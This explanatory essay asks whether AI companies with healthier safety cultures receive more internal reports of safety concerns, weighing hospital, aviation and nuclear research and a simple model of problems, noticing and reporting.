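# Do healthier safety cultures at AI companies produce more internal reports of safety concerns?

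## What does the prediction say?

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that shape how people in an organisation treat risks, including whether they speak up. The International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Hospitals and airlines adopted it later, and writers on AI now apply it to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Any of these companies can say that it takes safety seriously, but outsiders have few ways to check. One possible check is how many safety concerns a company's staff report internally each year.

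Suppose two AI companies have 1,000 employees each, and last year staff filed 10 internal safety reports at one and 100 at the other. It is hard to tell from these numbers which company has the better safety culture.

The prediction is that, among AI companies of similar size doing similar work, those with healthier safety cultures receive more internal reports of safety concerns, because their staff look harder for problems and are less afraid to mention them. Research on hospitals and airlines suggests this pattern, even though fewer reports can look like a sign of fewer problems. The best-known evidence is Amy Edmondson's study of hospital nursing teams, in which the better-led teams had more recorded drug errors.

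The rival prediction is that a better safety culture leads to fewer reports. People who care about risk follow procedures, test things properly and fix small faults early, so less goes wrong and there is less to report. There is evidence for this too. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) cites three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. They found that workplaces with better survey scores had fewer accidents and injuries, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.39. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relation.) But injuries are harder to keep quiet than worries, so these findings don't settle what happens to reports.

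Both effects can operate in one company at once, and the dispute is over which is larger. A company that halves its problems and triples the share of them that staff report gets 50% more reports than before. The Nuffield Trust's *In safe hands*, an analysis of safety data in English health care, warns that a high and rising number of recorded incidents does not necessarily mean that care is less safe. For example, staff identified more cases of sepsis once they became more aware of it. By the same reasoning, a high number alone does not show that safety is good.

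### The terms

Official definitions of safety culture tend to include speaking up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines safety culture as values and behaviours that put safety ahead of competing goals, and lists nine traits of a good one. One trait is an environment in which staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, meaning harm to their job, pay or standing for doing so. The NRC had issued a separate policy on this in 1996, after workers at the Millstone power station suffered retaliation for whistleblowing.

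*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies the idea to AI developers, calling it "risk culture", and explains why it matters. Senior managers make the major decisions on risk, but people several levels below them create and observe the risk. Someone at an AI developer may discover a new hazard by accident. If that person doesn't report it, management will underestimate the danger.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that culture affects which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, but does not carry out those actions for them. The prediction concerns whether employees think it normal to use a reporting channel such as a hotline, which a company can install in a week without changing its culture.

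A safety concern is a worry, raised by someone inside the organisation, that a system, practice or decision may cause harm. The prediction covers only concerns that staff raise internally. Reports to a regulator or a journalist are external disclosures and are counted separately.

The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) defines a near-miss roughly as an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether through luck or prevention. The US military health system's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (Health.mil, 2023) uses a narrower definition, which counts an event as a near-miss only if it never reached the patient. An event that reached the patient but did no damage is a "no-harm event". If a team at an AI company finds a flaw in a model's safeguards the day before release, it is a near-miss under both definitions. If the team finds the flaw a month after release, and nobody has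 exploited it, it is a near-miss only under the broader one. *Updating Eindhoven* (Woodier, Burnett and Sampson, 2024) asked health professionals, regulators and people from other high-risk industries what a near-miss is, and found no clear agreement. Two AI companies could therefore publish different near-miss totals for the same events.

The reporting rate is the number of reports divided by a measure of size or activity, such as staff, hospital admissions or flights. For the two companies above, it is 1 report per 100 employees at one and 10 per 100 at the other. If the company with 10 reports trained 5 large models that year and the company with 100 reports trained 50, both would have a rate of 2 reports per model. The prediction doesn't specify which measure to divide by, although the choice can eliminate a tenfold difference between companies.

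### Three kinds of report

"Safety report" covers at least three different acts, and a culture might affect each of them differently. The AI examples here are invented.

Someone may report their own error. For example, an engineer might discover that she ran a test for dangerous capabilities with the wrong settings, which made the model look weaker than it was, and tell the safety team. Often nobody else would have found out. She risks her reputation for competence, but the company can rerun the test before anyone relies on the original result.

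A hazard or near-miss report describes something a person noticed but may not have caused. For example, a researcher reading logs might see that an AI agent had working passwords to the company's live servers during a routine test but never used them. The researcher risks little by reporting this, except perhaps the goodwill of the colleague who set up the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats such events as early warnings and recommends that outside auditors ask whether a company has a culture of looking for dormant weaknesses before they cause incidents.

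An objection is a complaint about a decision by management. For example, the head of a product team decides to release a model before the safety tests are finished, and an employee writes to the board that this is reckless. The employee has to be willing to tell powerful people that they are wrong, and those people may reply that they weighed the risk and disagree. Objecting doesn't require skill at noticing problems, because the whole company may know about the decision.

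The number of objections is also hard to interpret. A wrong setting usually produces one error report, but an unpopular release could produce sixty objections or none. A jump in objections might mean that staff have become more willing to object or that management has become worse.

Advice to AI developers has often focused on reporting errors and hazards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations with very few accidents, as a model and notes that they encourage staff to report all mistakes and anomalies. A management decision is not a mistake or an anomaly, at least in management's view. Company policies can also leave out objections to such decisions. In its safety framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, commits to letting employees report "concerns about noncompliance" anonymously and to protecting them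 from retaliation. That wording does not clearly cover an employee who thinks a decision complies with the framework but is still dangerous. A finding about nurses who admit drug errors therefore does not automatically apply to engineers who oppose a launch.

### Why a survey of safety culture needs checking

People already grade AI companies on their culture. The xAI wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies on the text of their published safety policies. It gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture" because the company's framework clearly promises whistleblower protection but gives little detail. A company with the same text would get the same score even if nobody there dared to use the reporting channel. A confidential staff survey measures culture more directly, but employees may give the answers they think management wants.

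Waiting to see which companies have catastrophes would be the most direct way to check a survey, but it would be unacceptably dangerous and statistically weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Although the first is ten times as dangerous, there is about a 90% chance that neither has a catastrophe in ten years, in which case their records would look the same.

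Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests, where no outside fact settles how anxious a person is. The standard answer comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A "construct" is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or, in this case, safety culture. Cronbach and Meehl argued that when no single outside measure is good enough to check a test against, researchers should write down what the theory of the construct implies about what can be observed, then see whether the test scores fit that pattern.

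Their example is an imaginary test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on it correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A test of anxiety would produce this correlation, but so would a test of academic ambition. The scores also correlate with how tense a student's friends think he is and how badly he reasons after electric shocks. If the test measured ambition, scores should be related to social class and career aims, but they aren't. No single result proves that the test measures anxiety, but together they make that interpretation hard to avoid.

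An expected correlate is something observable that theory says should rise or fall with the quality being measured. The number of internal safety reports is a candidate for safety culture at AI companies. If the prediction is right, companies that score higher on a culture survey should also have higher reporting rates. Researchers could check this without waiting for a disaster.

The prediction treats more internal reports as an expected correlate of a healthier safety culture, not as part of its definition. Cronbach and Meehl mention a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which its designers checked by comparing churchgoers with people who stayed away. If the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast doubt on the questionnaire. But a perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, because some people attend church without much enthusiasm. Similarly,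 a company with few reports could have an excellent culture without refuting the prediction, which is about the tendency across companies.

### What one correlation can show

Morrow and colleagues ran such a check in the nuclear industry, using survey answers from 2,876 workers at 63 sites, 97% of all American nuclear sites. Since serious accidents at these plants are very rare, they compared each site's average survey score with lesser signs of trouble, such as emergency shutdowns and inspection findings. They stated beforehand that sites with better scores should have lower numbers on every measure.

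One of the measures was the number of safety allegations that plant workers took to the NRC. The researchers expected these external disclosures to fall as culture improved, because they thought people go to the regulator when they have lost faith in their own plant's procedures. Under the prediction, internal reports should rise instead. A company's total of "concerns raised" would therefore be useless for checking the prediction if it combined internal and external reports.

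The correlation between survey scores and allegations was −0.21 in 2010, the year of the survey, and −0.36 in 2011. Only the 2011 correlation was statistically significant, but the two results are broadly consistent. With 63 sites, a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.44 to +0.04, a range that includes the 2011 result.

If the prediction succeeds, researchers can go on believing that the survey measures safety culture. Cronbach and Meehl insist that success never proves this, because something else may explain the match. They also give more weight to successful predictions that differ from one another. This matters for AI companies because many culture surveys ask people whether they feel able to report problems. Finding more reports at companies where staff say yes would be useful, but feeling able to report and actually reporting are closely related.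 The finding would provide less evidence about the rest of safety culture, such as whether managers delay a launch when a test goes badly.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose researchers survey ten AI companies and find no relation between safety culture scores and reporting rates. That result alone would not show why. The survey may be inaccurate, perhaps because frightened employees gave flattering answers. The theory may be wrong, and good cultures prevent so many problems that employees' greater willingness to report does not raise the reporting rate. Or the counts may not be comparable, if one company logs every chat message that expresses concern and another logs only hotline reports.

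Researchers can abuse this freedom to choose what to blame for a failed prediction. In the nuclear study, the researchers predicted that the overall survey score would be related to the rate of workplace accidents, but found no significant relation in either year. They concluded that accident rates are less relevant to safety culture than their other measures. They had a reason, since accidents are rare and leave out the many small events that don't injure anyone. But they had chosen the measure themselves, and blamed it only after the prediction failed. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's procedure for checking measures, so nobody knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid.

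AI companies would be strongly tempted to read any number of reports as a good sign, because the prediction and its rival together cover every outcome. A company could say that it has many reports because its staff speak freely, or few because there is little to report. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise a theory after a failure, provided they test the revised version on fresh data. So anyone using report counts as a check has to say in advance whether each kind of report should become more or less common, and accept the result if the opposite happens.

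## Why would a better safety culture produce more reports?

Before a problem at an AI company becomes a report, someone has to notice it and then decide to report it. The number of reports in a year is therefore the product of three numbers:

reports = N × d × r

N is the number of underlying problems (reportable events and hazards) that exist that year, noticed or not. The noticing share, d, is the fraction of these that someone at the company notices. The reporting share, r, is the fraction of noticed problems that someone reports. The formula ignores false alarms and duplicate reports, so it only approximates real counts.

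A better safety culture should lower N but raise d and r. Reports increase only if d × r rises by a bigger factor than N falls. If N halves, d × r has to more than double.

### Four imaginary companies

Labs A, B and C have progressively better safety cultures. Lab D is as bad as Lab A at noticing and reporting problems, but has many more of them.

| Lab | N | d | r | Reports | Unreported problems |
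|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40 | 360 |
| B | 250 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 105 | 145 |
| C | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 | 19 |
| D | 1,050 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 105 | 945 |

As predicted, Lab B has more than twice as many reports as Lab A despite having 38% fewer problems, because its staff report 42% of problems and Lab A's staff report 10%. Lab C has 60% fewer problems than Lab B, but the share that staff report less than doubles, from 42% to 81%. Reports therefore drop from 105 to 81, even though Lab C is the best of the four.

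Lab C could not have matched Lab B's count, because neither d nor r can exceed 1, so a company with 100 problems can't have more than 100 genuine reports. At Lab A, d × r could still rise tenfold, but at Lab B it can't rise by a factor of 2.5. The prediction is therefore most plausible among companies whose staff report few of their problems, and it should fail among excellent ones.

Labs B and D have the same number of reports, but managers are unaware of 145 problems at Lab B and 945 at Lab D, so nobody could tell the two labs apart from the report count alone.

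Lab D may also be bigger than Lab A or do more dangerous work, without having a worse culture. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006), a study of 33 companies, raises the same problem for physical injuries. Earlier research had linked a strong safety climate to fewer injuries, but had rarely accounted for some industries being more hazardous than others. Safety climate means employees' shared perceptions of safety at work, which is roughly what a culture survey measures. Dividing reports by the number of staff would correct for Lab D's size but not for the danger of its work.

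### What changes the number of problems

*Achieving a safe culture* (James Reason, 1998) describes how a poor culture creates more problems. Staff make more mistakes when training and procedures are bad, and they break more rules when they believe output matters more than safety. Managers also leave known faults unfixed. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, for example, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later said there was always something more pressing to do than balance the books.

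The link between safety culture and injuries seems to run in both directions. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined 11 results from studies that measured the safety climate of a group or workplace before its injuries. The average correlation was −0.24, so a better climate tended to precede fewer injuries. But they estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18 depending on the setting, so a better climate may not reduce injuries everywhere. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.29, when the injuries came first, so injuries may also lower employees' opinion of their company's safety.

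These figures could also understate how many injuries a good climate prevents. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported. If staff in good climates report more of their injuries, their workplaces will look more dangerous than they are.

### What makes people notice problems

Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, note that people who review auditors' working papers for errors rarely detect more than half of those that researchers plant. By that standard, Lab A's noticing share of 0.5 isn't especially low.

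Training and monitoring can raise d, the noticing share. Interviews in an error-management study published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) suggested that flight crews catch errors by scanning systematically, checking each other's work and expecting errors to happen. An AI company could teach its researchers what a compromised test looks like, or pay people to read the logs of its AI agents. A company that cares about safety is more likely to spend money on this. But a new automated log scanner might double d, and with it the number of reports, even if nobody's attitude to risk changed.

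### What makes people report them

People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) surveyed 135 American construction workers for *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*. Thirty-six said they had at some point failed to report an injury at work, and they could choose several reasons from a list. The most common, chosen by 26, was that the injury was too small. Nine feared contractors wouldn't hire them again if they filed a claim. Four said reporting took so long that they fell behind on their work, and four worried their report would lead to a new safety rule that made the job harder.

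Only 22% of the workers who received the survey returned it, so the exact proportions may not be reliable. Still, it is even easier to decide that a near-miss is "too small to report", because nobody was hurt. A company might get more reports just by telling staff that small incidents are worth reporting.

Moore and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 37 construction companies, in which those with a poor safety climate had significantly higher rates of under-reporting. This supports the prediction more directly than the injury correlations do, because it links culture to the share of incidents that get reported.

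People also need to expect that a report will achieve something. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* lists fear of blame and doubt that reporting leads to improvement among the reasons health workers don't report. Ivey Business Journal's *Mistakes Happen* recommends that organisations respond to reports with problem-solving teams or similar projects, so that staff have reason to believe reporting helps.

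Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011), in *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, modeled this decision mathematically. A firm has two workers and may have to dismiss one if demand falls. If neither has reported an accident, it chooses at random. If only one has, it dismisses him, because the report suggests that he is accident-prone. Suppose the chance of a dismissal is 20% and one worker has reported nothing. The other has a 10% chance of losing his job if he stays silent and a 20% chance if he reports. If he reports and keeps his job, the firm will make his work safer. If losing the job would cost him $50,000, reporting costs him $5,000 on average, so he reports only if the safety improvement is worth more to him than that.

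The model implies that workers report less when dismissals are likely, and that this effect is weaker for severe accidents, which they have more reason to prevent. Austrian employment records from 2000 to 2006 fit this pattern. Workers who reported accidents were more likely to lose their jobs later. Where the risk of dismissal was high, workers reported fewer moderate accidents, but the researchers found no such effect for severe ones.

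A researcher at an AI company has less to gain from reporting than the injured worker in the model, even if both fear dismissal equally. The worker reports to protect his own health, whereas a researcher who reports that an AI model could help strangers make a weapon bears all the risk to her career while almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

### Reporting culture and just culture

Reason's theory of how an organisation gets its staff to report is the best known. He argued that industries with many layers of protection have too few accidents to learn from, so they have to learn from near-misses and other "free lessons". This requires a reporting culture, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near-misses.

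Drawing on the designers of two aviation reporting systems, he listed several things that persuade people to report: protecting reporters' identities, making reports easy to file, replying quickly and usefully, and separating the department that collects reports from the one that disciplines people. But he thought trust mattered more than any of these, and that it depended on a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between honest error and culpable conduct. Without that understanding, an engineer who has made an honest mistake can't tell whether reporting it will get her thanked or fired.

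The line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is hard to draw. Reason describes three aircraft technicians who miss the same crack in a fuselage at night. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as his airline requires. The second just walks under the plane with a torch to save effort. The third also uses only a torch, but because the stand is broken, there are no lights and the plane is about to leave. The second and third both break the rules, but Reason considers the third a victim of circumstances for which the company was responsible.

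He recommends a "substitution test", which means considering whether someone else with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, blaming the person is pointless. An AI engineer who misreads a confusing evaluation result would usually pass, but one who skips the evaluation and invents a result would not.

Reason rejected a "no-blame" culture, in which nobody is punished. Workers usually know which colleagues are reckless, and they lose faith in managers who tolerate them. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he wrote that aviation organisations which had tried to separate culpable acts from blameless ones judged only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable. Staff could therefore report most of their unsafe acts without fear, provided they believed that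 the organisation would punish only the culpable ones.

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) argued that the complete absence of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet nuclear industry had kept its accidents secret for decades, even from people who worked in it. On the night of the explosion, the operators switched off one safety system after another and didn't recognise the danger until the last minute. A lack of reports can therefore lower the share of problems that staff notice later, because they never learn what a dangerous situation looks like.

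Reason's account explains why trust should raise the reporting share, but adopting the name "just culture" doesn't guarantee trust. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* says that health care organisations most often decide how to respond to an error by how much harm it did. Staff can therefore hardly predict whether they will be blamed, since the same mistake may kill one patient and leave another unharmed. According to the article, American nurses already feared being blamed for faults in the system before a court convicted one of them, RaDonda Vaught.

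It is also uncertain how much organisations learn from the reports they get. Dekker and Laursen found little empirical evidence that the amount of reporting is connected to the kind or quality of learning that follows. If a company collects reports but fixes nothing, N stays high, and so may the number of reports. The Global Aviation Information Network goes too far when it claims that any increase in reporting "should be seen as a healthy safety indicator", because reports would also rise, from 40 to 105, if Lab A deteriorated into Lab D.

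### Events that nobody can hide

Some events are so visible that everyone learns of them whether or not staff want to report them. For these, d and r are both close to 1 in any culture, so the count is roughly N. Making people more honest can't raise that count, so a better culture can only lower it, by preventing some of the events, or leave it unchanged.

Near-misses are much easier to keep quiet about because no harm occurred. Both d and r may therefore start low, with plenty of room to rise. A more precise prediction is that near-miss reports should become more common as safety culture improves, while events too visible to hide should not.

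Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, used the same contrast to investigate why recorded workplace accidents fall when unemployment rises. Work might become safer because people are less rushed, or workers might hide injuries because they fear losing their jobs. Nobody can hide a death at work, so deaths should fall only if work really becomes safer. In data from 16 OECD countries, non-fatal accidents fell as unemployment rose, but fatal accidents showed no such pattern. Boone and van Ours concluded that reporting had changed and safety had not. The evidence isn't conclusive, since deaths are rare and may have different causes from non-fatal injuries, but the pattern is hard to explain if recessions make all work safer.

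Suppose the four imaginary labs each have one failure that nobody can hide, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's database, for every 50 underlying problems. Lab A would have 8 of these failures, Lab B 5, Lab C 2 and Lab D 21. Labs B and D have the same number of reports, but Lab D has about four times as many visible failures. Comparing Labs A and B is harder, because a difference between 8 and 5 in a single year could easily be luck.

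Researchers would have to choose the visible events carefully, because serious events are not always visible. If someone copied an AI company's most capable model, the result could be a disaster that the public never heard about. Beus and colleagues expected a good safety climate to predict minor injuries better than severe ones, but found no meaningful difference. This was a weak test of whether hidden and visible events differ, because only two of the 11 results covered severe injuries alone, and workers can conceal many severe injuries too.

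### Does the prediction rule anything out?

With only the formula, an AI company can read any number of reports as a good sign. N, d and r are all unknown, so someone defending the prediction can always find values that produce the observed number.

Adding visible events makes the prediction falsifiable. Suppose AI companies with better culture scores had fewer near-miss reports but just as many visible failures. The failures would suggest that N had not fallen, so staff must be noticing or reporting a smaller share of problems, contrary to the theory. If those companies had more of both, the most likely explanation would be that they do more work or riskier work, and the extra reports would not be evidence of a healthy culture.

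People can quickly become more willing to report problems. In Danish air traffic control, reports rose from 15 to 980 in the first year after a new law protected reporters from punishment. Fixing the causes of problems usually takes longer, so a company that improves its safety culture should see reports rise first and perhaps fall later. An immediate fall would count against the prediction, unless staff were already reporting most problems.

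A company with a good culture score, few near-miss reports and few visible failures is hard to interpret. It might be like Lab C, or the rival prediction might be correct and prevention might outweigh reporting. Someone defending the claim that a better culture produces more reports could excuse every low count by saying the company is like Lab C. That excuse is reasonable only with separate evidence that staff already notice and report most problems, for instance from planting errors and counting how many get reported. The defender should also have to name the companies like Lab C before anyone sees the counts.

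## What have hospital studies found?

Most research on whether a better safety culture produces more reports comes from hospitals, but the studies measure reporting differently. Some count recorded reports, which are the entries in a hospital's or a country's incident system. Others ask staff how many reports they remember filing in the past year, or how often they think their colleagues report mistakes. These measures can give different results. For example, a nurse may believe that her colleagues report everything while the incident system contains almost no entries.

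### Edmondson's eight nursing units

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) begins with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed that a bag that should have held heparin, which prevents blood clots, held lidocaine instead. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health professionals had shared responsibility for their care since the prescription. Edmondson thought that failing to notice an error mattered as much as making one, and she wanted to know whether some teams were better at catching errors.

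Edmondson joined a group of Harvard researchers who were measuring drug errors, and expected well-led teams with good working relationships to make fewer of them. The researchers drew eight units at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted avoidable drug events that harmed a patient or could have. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days across the units. Edmondson separately sent a survey about teamwork and leadership to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

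Units that scored better on the survey had more detected errors, the opposite of what she expected. Staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching, how well the manager set direction, and the quality of relationships in the unit each correlated at 0.74 with the unit's error rate. Staff ratings of the unit's performance correlated with it at 0.76.

When Edmondson controlled for how sick patients were, the relationship became slightly stronger, which suggests that the best teams weren't simply getting the sickest patients. She also found no relationship between the survey ratings and harmful drug reactions that didn't involve human error. These reactions should have been more common in the well-led units if patients there had just been taking more drugs, or if investigators had searched those units harder.

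Edmondson suspected that staff in the well-led units found it easier to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error data, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, although one unit clearly did not fit the pattern. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, he saw that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse said a mistake had left her feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

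The correlation with coaching differed by how investigators learned of the errors. It was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because staff had volunteered them. For errors that chart review also found, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Investigators can find an error in a chart even if the nurse who made it is too frightened to mention it. So good coaching may have affected how many errors staff revealed more than how many they made, which would mean a higher reporting share in the formula.

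These findings all come from eight units. With so few, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The four high correlations also aren't independent evidence, since they come from the same people rating the same eight units. Edmondson also looked directly at how willing staff said they were to report errors. This had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, too weak to be statistically significant in such a small sample.

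Edmondson wrote that actual errors "are confounded inextricably with detected errors", so she couldn't say whether the open units made more mistakes, fewer, or the same number. She also couldn't fully separate noticing errors from reporting them. The well-led units also recorded more errors that someone had intercepted before they reached a patient, so their staff may have been more alert as well as more candid.

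Later retellings are often less careful. In an article on a 2019 talk by Edmondson, the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, wrote that further investigation "proved her right" that better teams are more willing to talk about mistakes. The 1996 data support a weaker claim, that willingness to report varies with how open a unit's leaders seem to be. This idea grew into what Edmondson later called psychological safety, the belief within a team that people won't be punished or ridiculed for admitting errors or raising problems. The 1996 paper doesn't use the term.

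The hospital findings also concern smaller groups than the prediction about AI companies, which compares whole organisations. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences were between work groups of about 4 to 20 people, and that units in the same hospital could differ sharply. If one team at an AI company reported everything and another hid everything, the company's total number of reports would look average.

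### English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) collects incident reports from its hospitals in one database, the National Reporting and Learning System, so researchers can compare organisations by the reports they record. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared all of England's acute hospitals this way. Staff at hospitals with higher reporting rates gave more positive answers about safety culture and incident reporting in the independent NHS Staff Survey. These hospitals also had better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims.

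Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller proportion of reports in hospitals that reported more. Falls are relatively hard to overlook, and Hutchinson and colleagues concluded that the high-reporting hospitals were probably reporting more of the other kinds of incident. For example, if two hospitals each report 100 falls, but the first reports 100 other incidents and the second reports 300, falls make up half of the first hospital's reports and a quarter of the second's. This fits the idea that culture most affects the reporting of events that staff could keep quiet about, although a hospital that prevented more falls would show the same pattern.

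Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, repeated the analysis with more data. They obtained reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, and studied 2011 in detail. The median trust recorded 5.87 reports per 100 admissions that year. The researchers compared each trust's reporting rate with its staff's answers to nine survey questions.

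| Staff survey question (shortened) | Correlation with reporting rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| The trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 | Yes |
| I reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | Yes |
| The trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | Yes |
| The trust acts to prevent further incidents | 0.13 | No |
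| I saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | No |
| The trust treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 | No |
| The trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

Every correlation has the predicted sign. Six of the nine are significant, when fewer than one would be expected to be significant by chance if culture had no effect. But the correlations are small. With a correlation of 0.26, a trust that scores above the median for encouraging reporting has about a 58% chance of also being above the median for reports, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Detecting a correlation of that size reliably takes more than a hundred organisations, and there are far fewer frontier AI companies than that.

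The weakness is somewhat surprising, because reporting in English hospitals had plenty of room to rise. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with patients' case notes, which suggested that the national reporting system captured only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. That puts d × r at around 0.05, so it could in principle have risen twentyfold.

Poor measurement may be part of the explanation. Staff answers about whether they had personally reported an incident in the last month correlated at only 0.18 with the number of reports their trust recorded. The two figures measure nearly the same behaviour, so they should presumably match much more closely. The median trust had only 399 survey respondents, many of whom may have worked in departments that file few reports. If the survey is this noisy, the true relationship between culture and reporting could be much stronger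 than 0.26.

Trusts where more staff had seen an incident had only slightly higher reporting rates (the correlation was 0.09). The link should have been clearly stronger if trusts' report counts differed mainly because some had more incidents for staff to notice. This hints that differences in willingness to report mattered more than differences in what there was to report, but a yes-or-no question about whether staff saw an incident in one month is a crude measure of how many problems a hospital has.

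A much larger change took place over time. Staff filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, while hospitals were still joining the system, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. It is implausible that English hospitals became that much more dangerous, so report counts can evidently multiply because a channel exists and people get used to it. This makes it risky to compare an organisation that has just opened a reporting channel with one that has had a channel for years.

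Howell and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They had expected hospitals with lower death rates to report more, since both should follow from a good safety culture. Patient satisfaction was not significantly related to reporting either. Hutchinson and colleagues had also found no link between reporting and mortality.

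The null result weakens the case for using report counts to measure safety more than it weakens the claim about culture. Most hospital deaths are not caused by errors, and Howell and colleagues note that hospital mortality figures are only weakly related to avoidable deaths. A hospital's culture could therefore affect how much its staff report without visibly changing its death rate. The result equally weakens the case for reading a high count as a sign of danger, because high-reporting hospitals should then have had more deaths.

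Reports of deaths differed a little from reports in general. They were slightly more common at trusts with higher mortality, with a correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.05). One would expect this if reports of events that are hard to hide follow the real level of harm more closely than other reports do. But the evidence is weak because there were only 688 reports of deaths in the year, fewer than five per trust.

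Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. Their results justify this advice, because a regulator cannot learn much about any one hospital from a factor that explains so little of the variation between hospitals, even if the association is real on average.

Howell and colleagues' litigation figures do not show that high-reporting hospitals are safer, although they state in the abstract that hospitals with more incident reports had significantly fewer litigation claims, and suggest that this reflects a stronger safety culture. The correlation between claims per bed and total reports was −0.15 (p = 0.12), so a correlation at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in eight if the two were unrelated. After they accounted for staffing and other characteristics, p was 0.49. The only significant result for claims was that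 trusts with more claims had more reported harm (coefficient 9.30, p = 0.01). Howell and colleagues call this association negative in their results section and positive in their discussion, where they suggest that staff may report harm because they expect the patient to sue.

### Units where better habits went with fewer reports

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) provide the clearest contrary evidence in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*. They surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units at ten American Catholic hospitals, then counted the medication errors that staff recorded in the hospitals' incident systems over the next six months. Units averaged about 12 recorded errors each.

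The survey measured "safety organizing", meaning habits such as discussing errors and how to learn from them, and questioning the usual way of doing things. This is close to what most people mean by a good safety culture. Units that scored one point higher on the seven-point scale had about 29% fewer reported errors, after controlling for unit size, staffing and nurses' experience.

The survey also asked whether nurses trusted their manager to be fair and honest. Unlike safety organizing, trust was associated with more reported errors, about 22% more for each additional point. Trust varied more between units than safety organizing did, so the typical effects were similar in size. A unit one standard deviation above average in safety organizing had about 11% fewer reported errors, and a unit equally far above average in trust had about 16% more.

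In terms of the formula, a natural explanation is that good safety habits lower N while trust in the manager raises r. A study that combined the two into one culture score could find more reports, fewer reports or no difference, depending on which varied more.

Vogus and Sutcliffe also found that the two factors interacted. Their coefficients imply that high-trust units had nearly twice as many reported errors as low-trust units where safety organizing was weak, but about 7% fewer where it was strong. This resembles the pattern among Labs A, B and C, but it warrants caution because the simple correlation between trust and reported errors was only 0.04, so the positive effect appears only after the statistical controls.

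Vogus and Sutcliffe preferred a simpler reading, in which fewer reported errors mean safer care and trust makes good habits more effective. They acknowledged that the opposite view is intuitively appealing but said that most empirical studies contradict it. Among others, they cited Hofmann and Mark (2006), which used a random national sample of American hospitals and counted open and constructive responses to errors as part of safety climate. If openness mainly increased reporting, that study should have had a good chance of detecting it.

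Two other findings support their interpretation. Earlier research had linked better safety climates and habits to fewer back injuries among nurses and fewer patient falls. In their own data, managers of units with many reported errors rated those units worse on quality of care.

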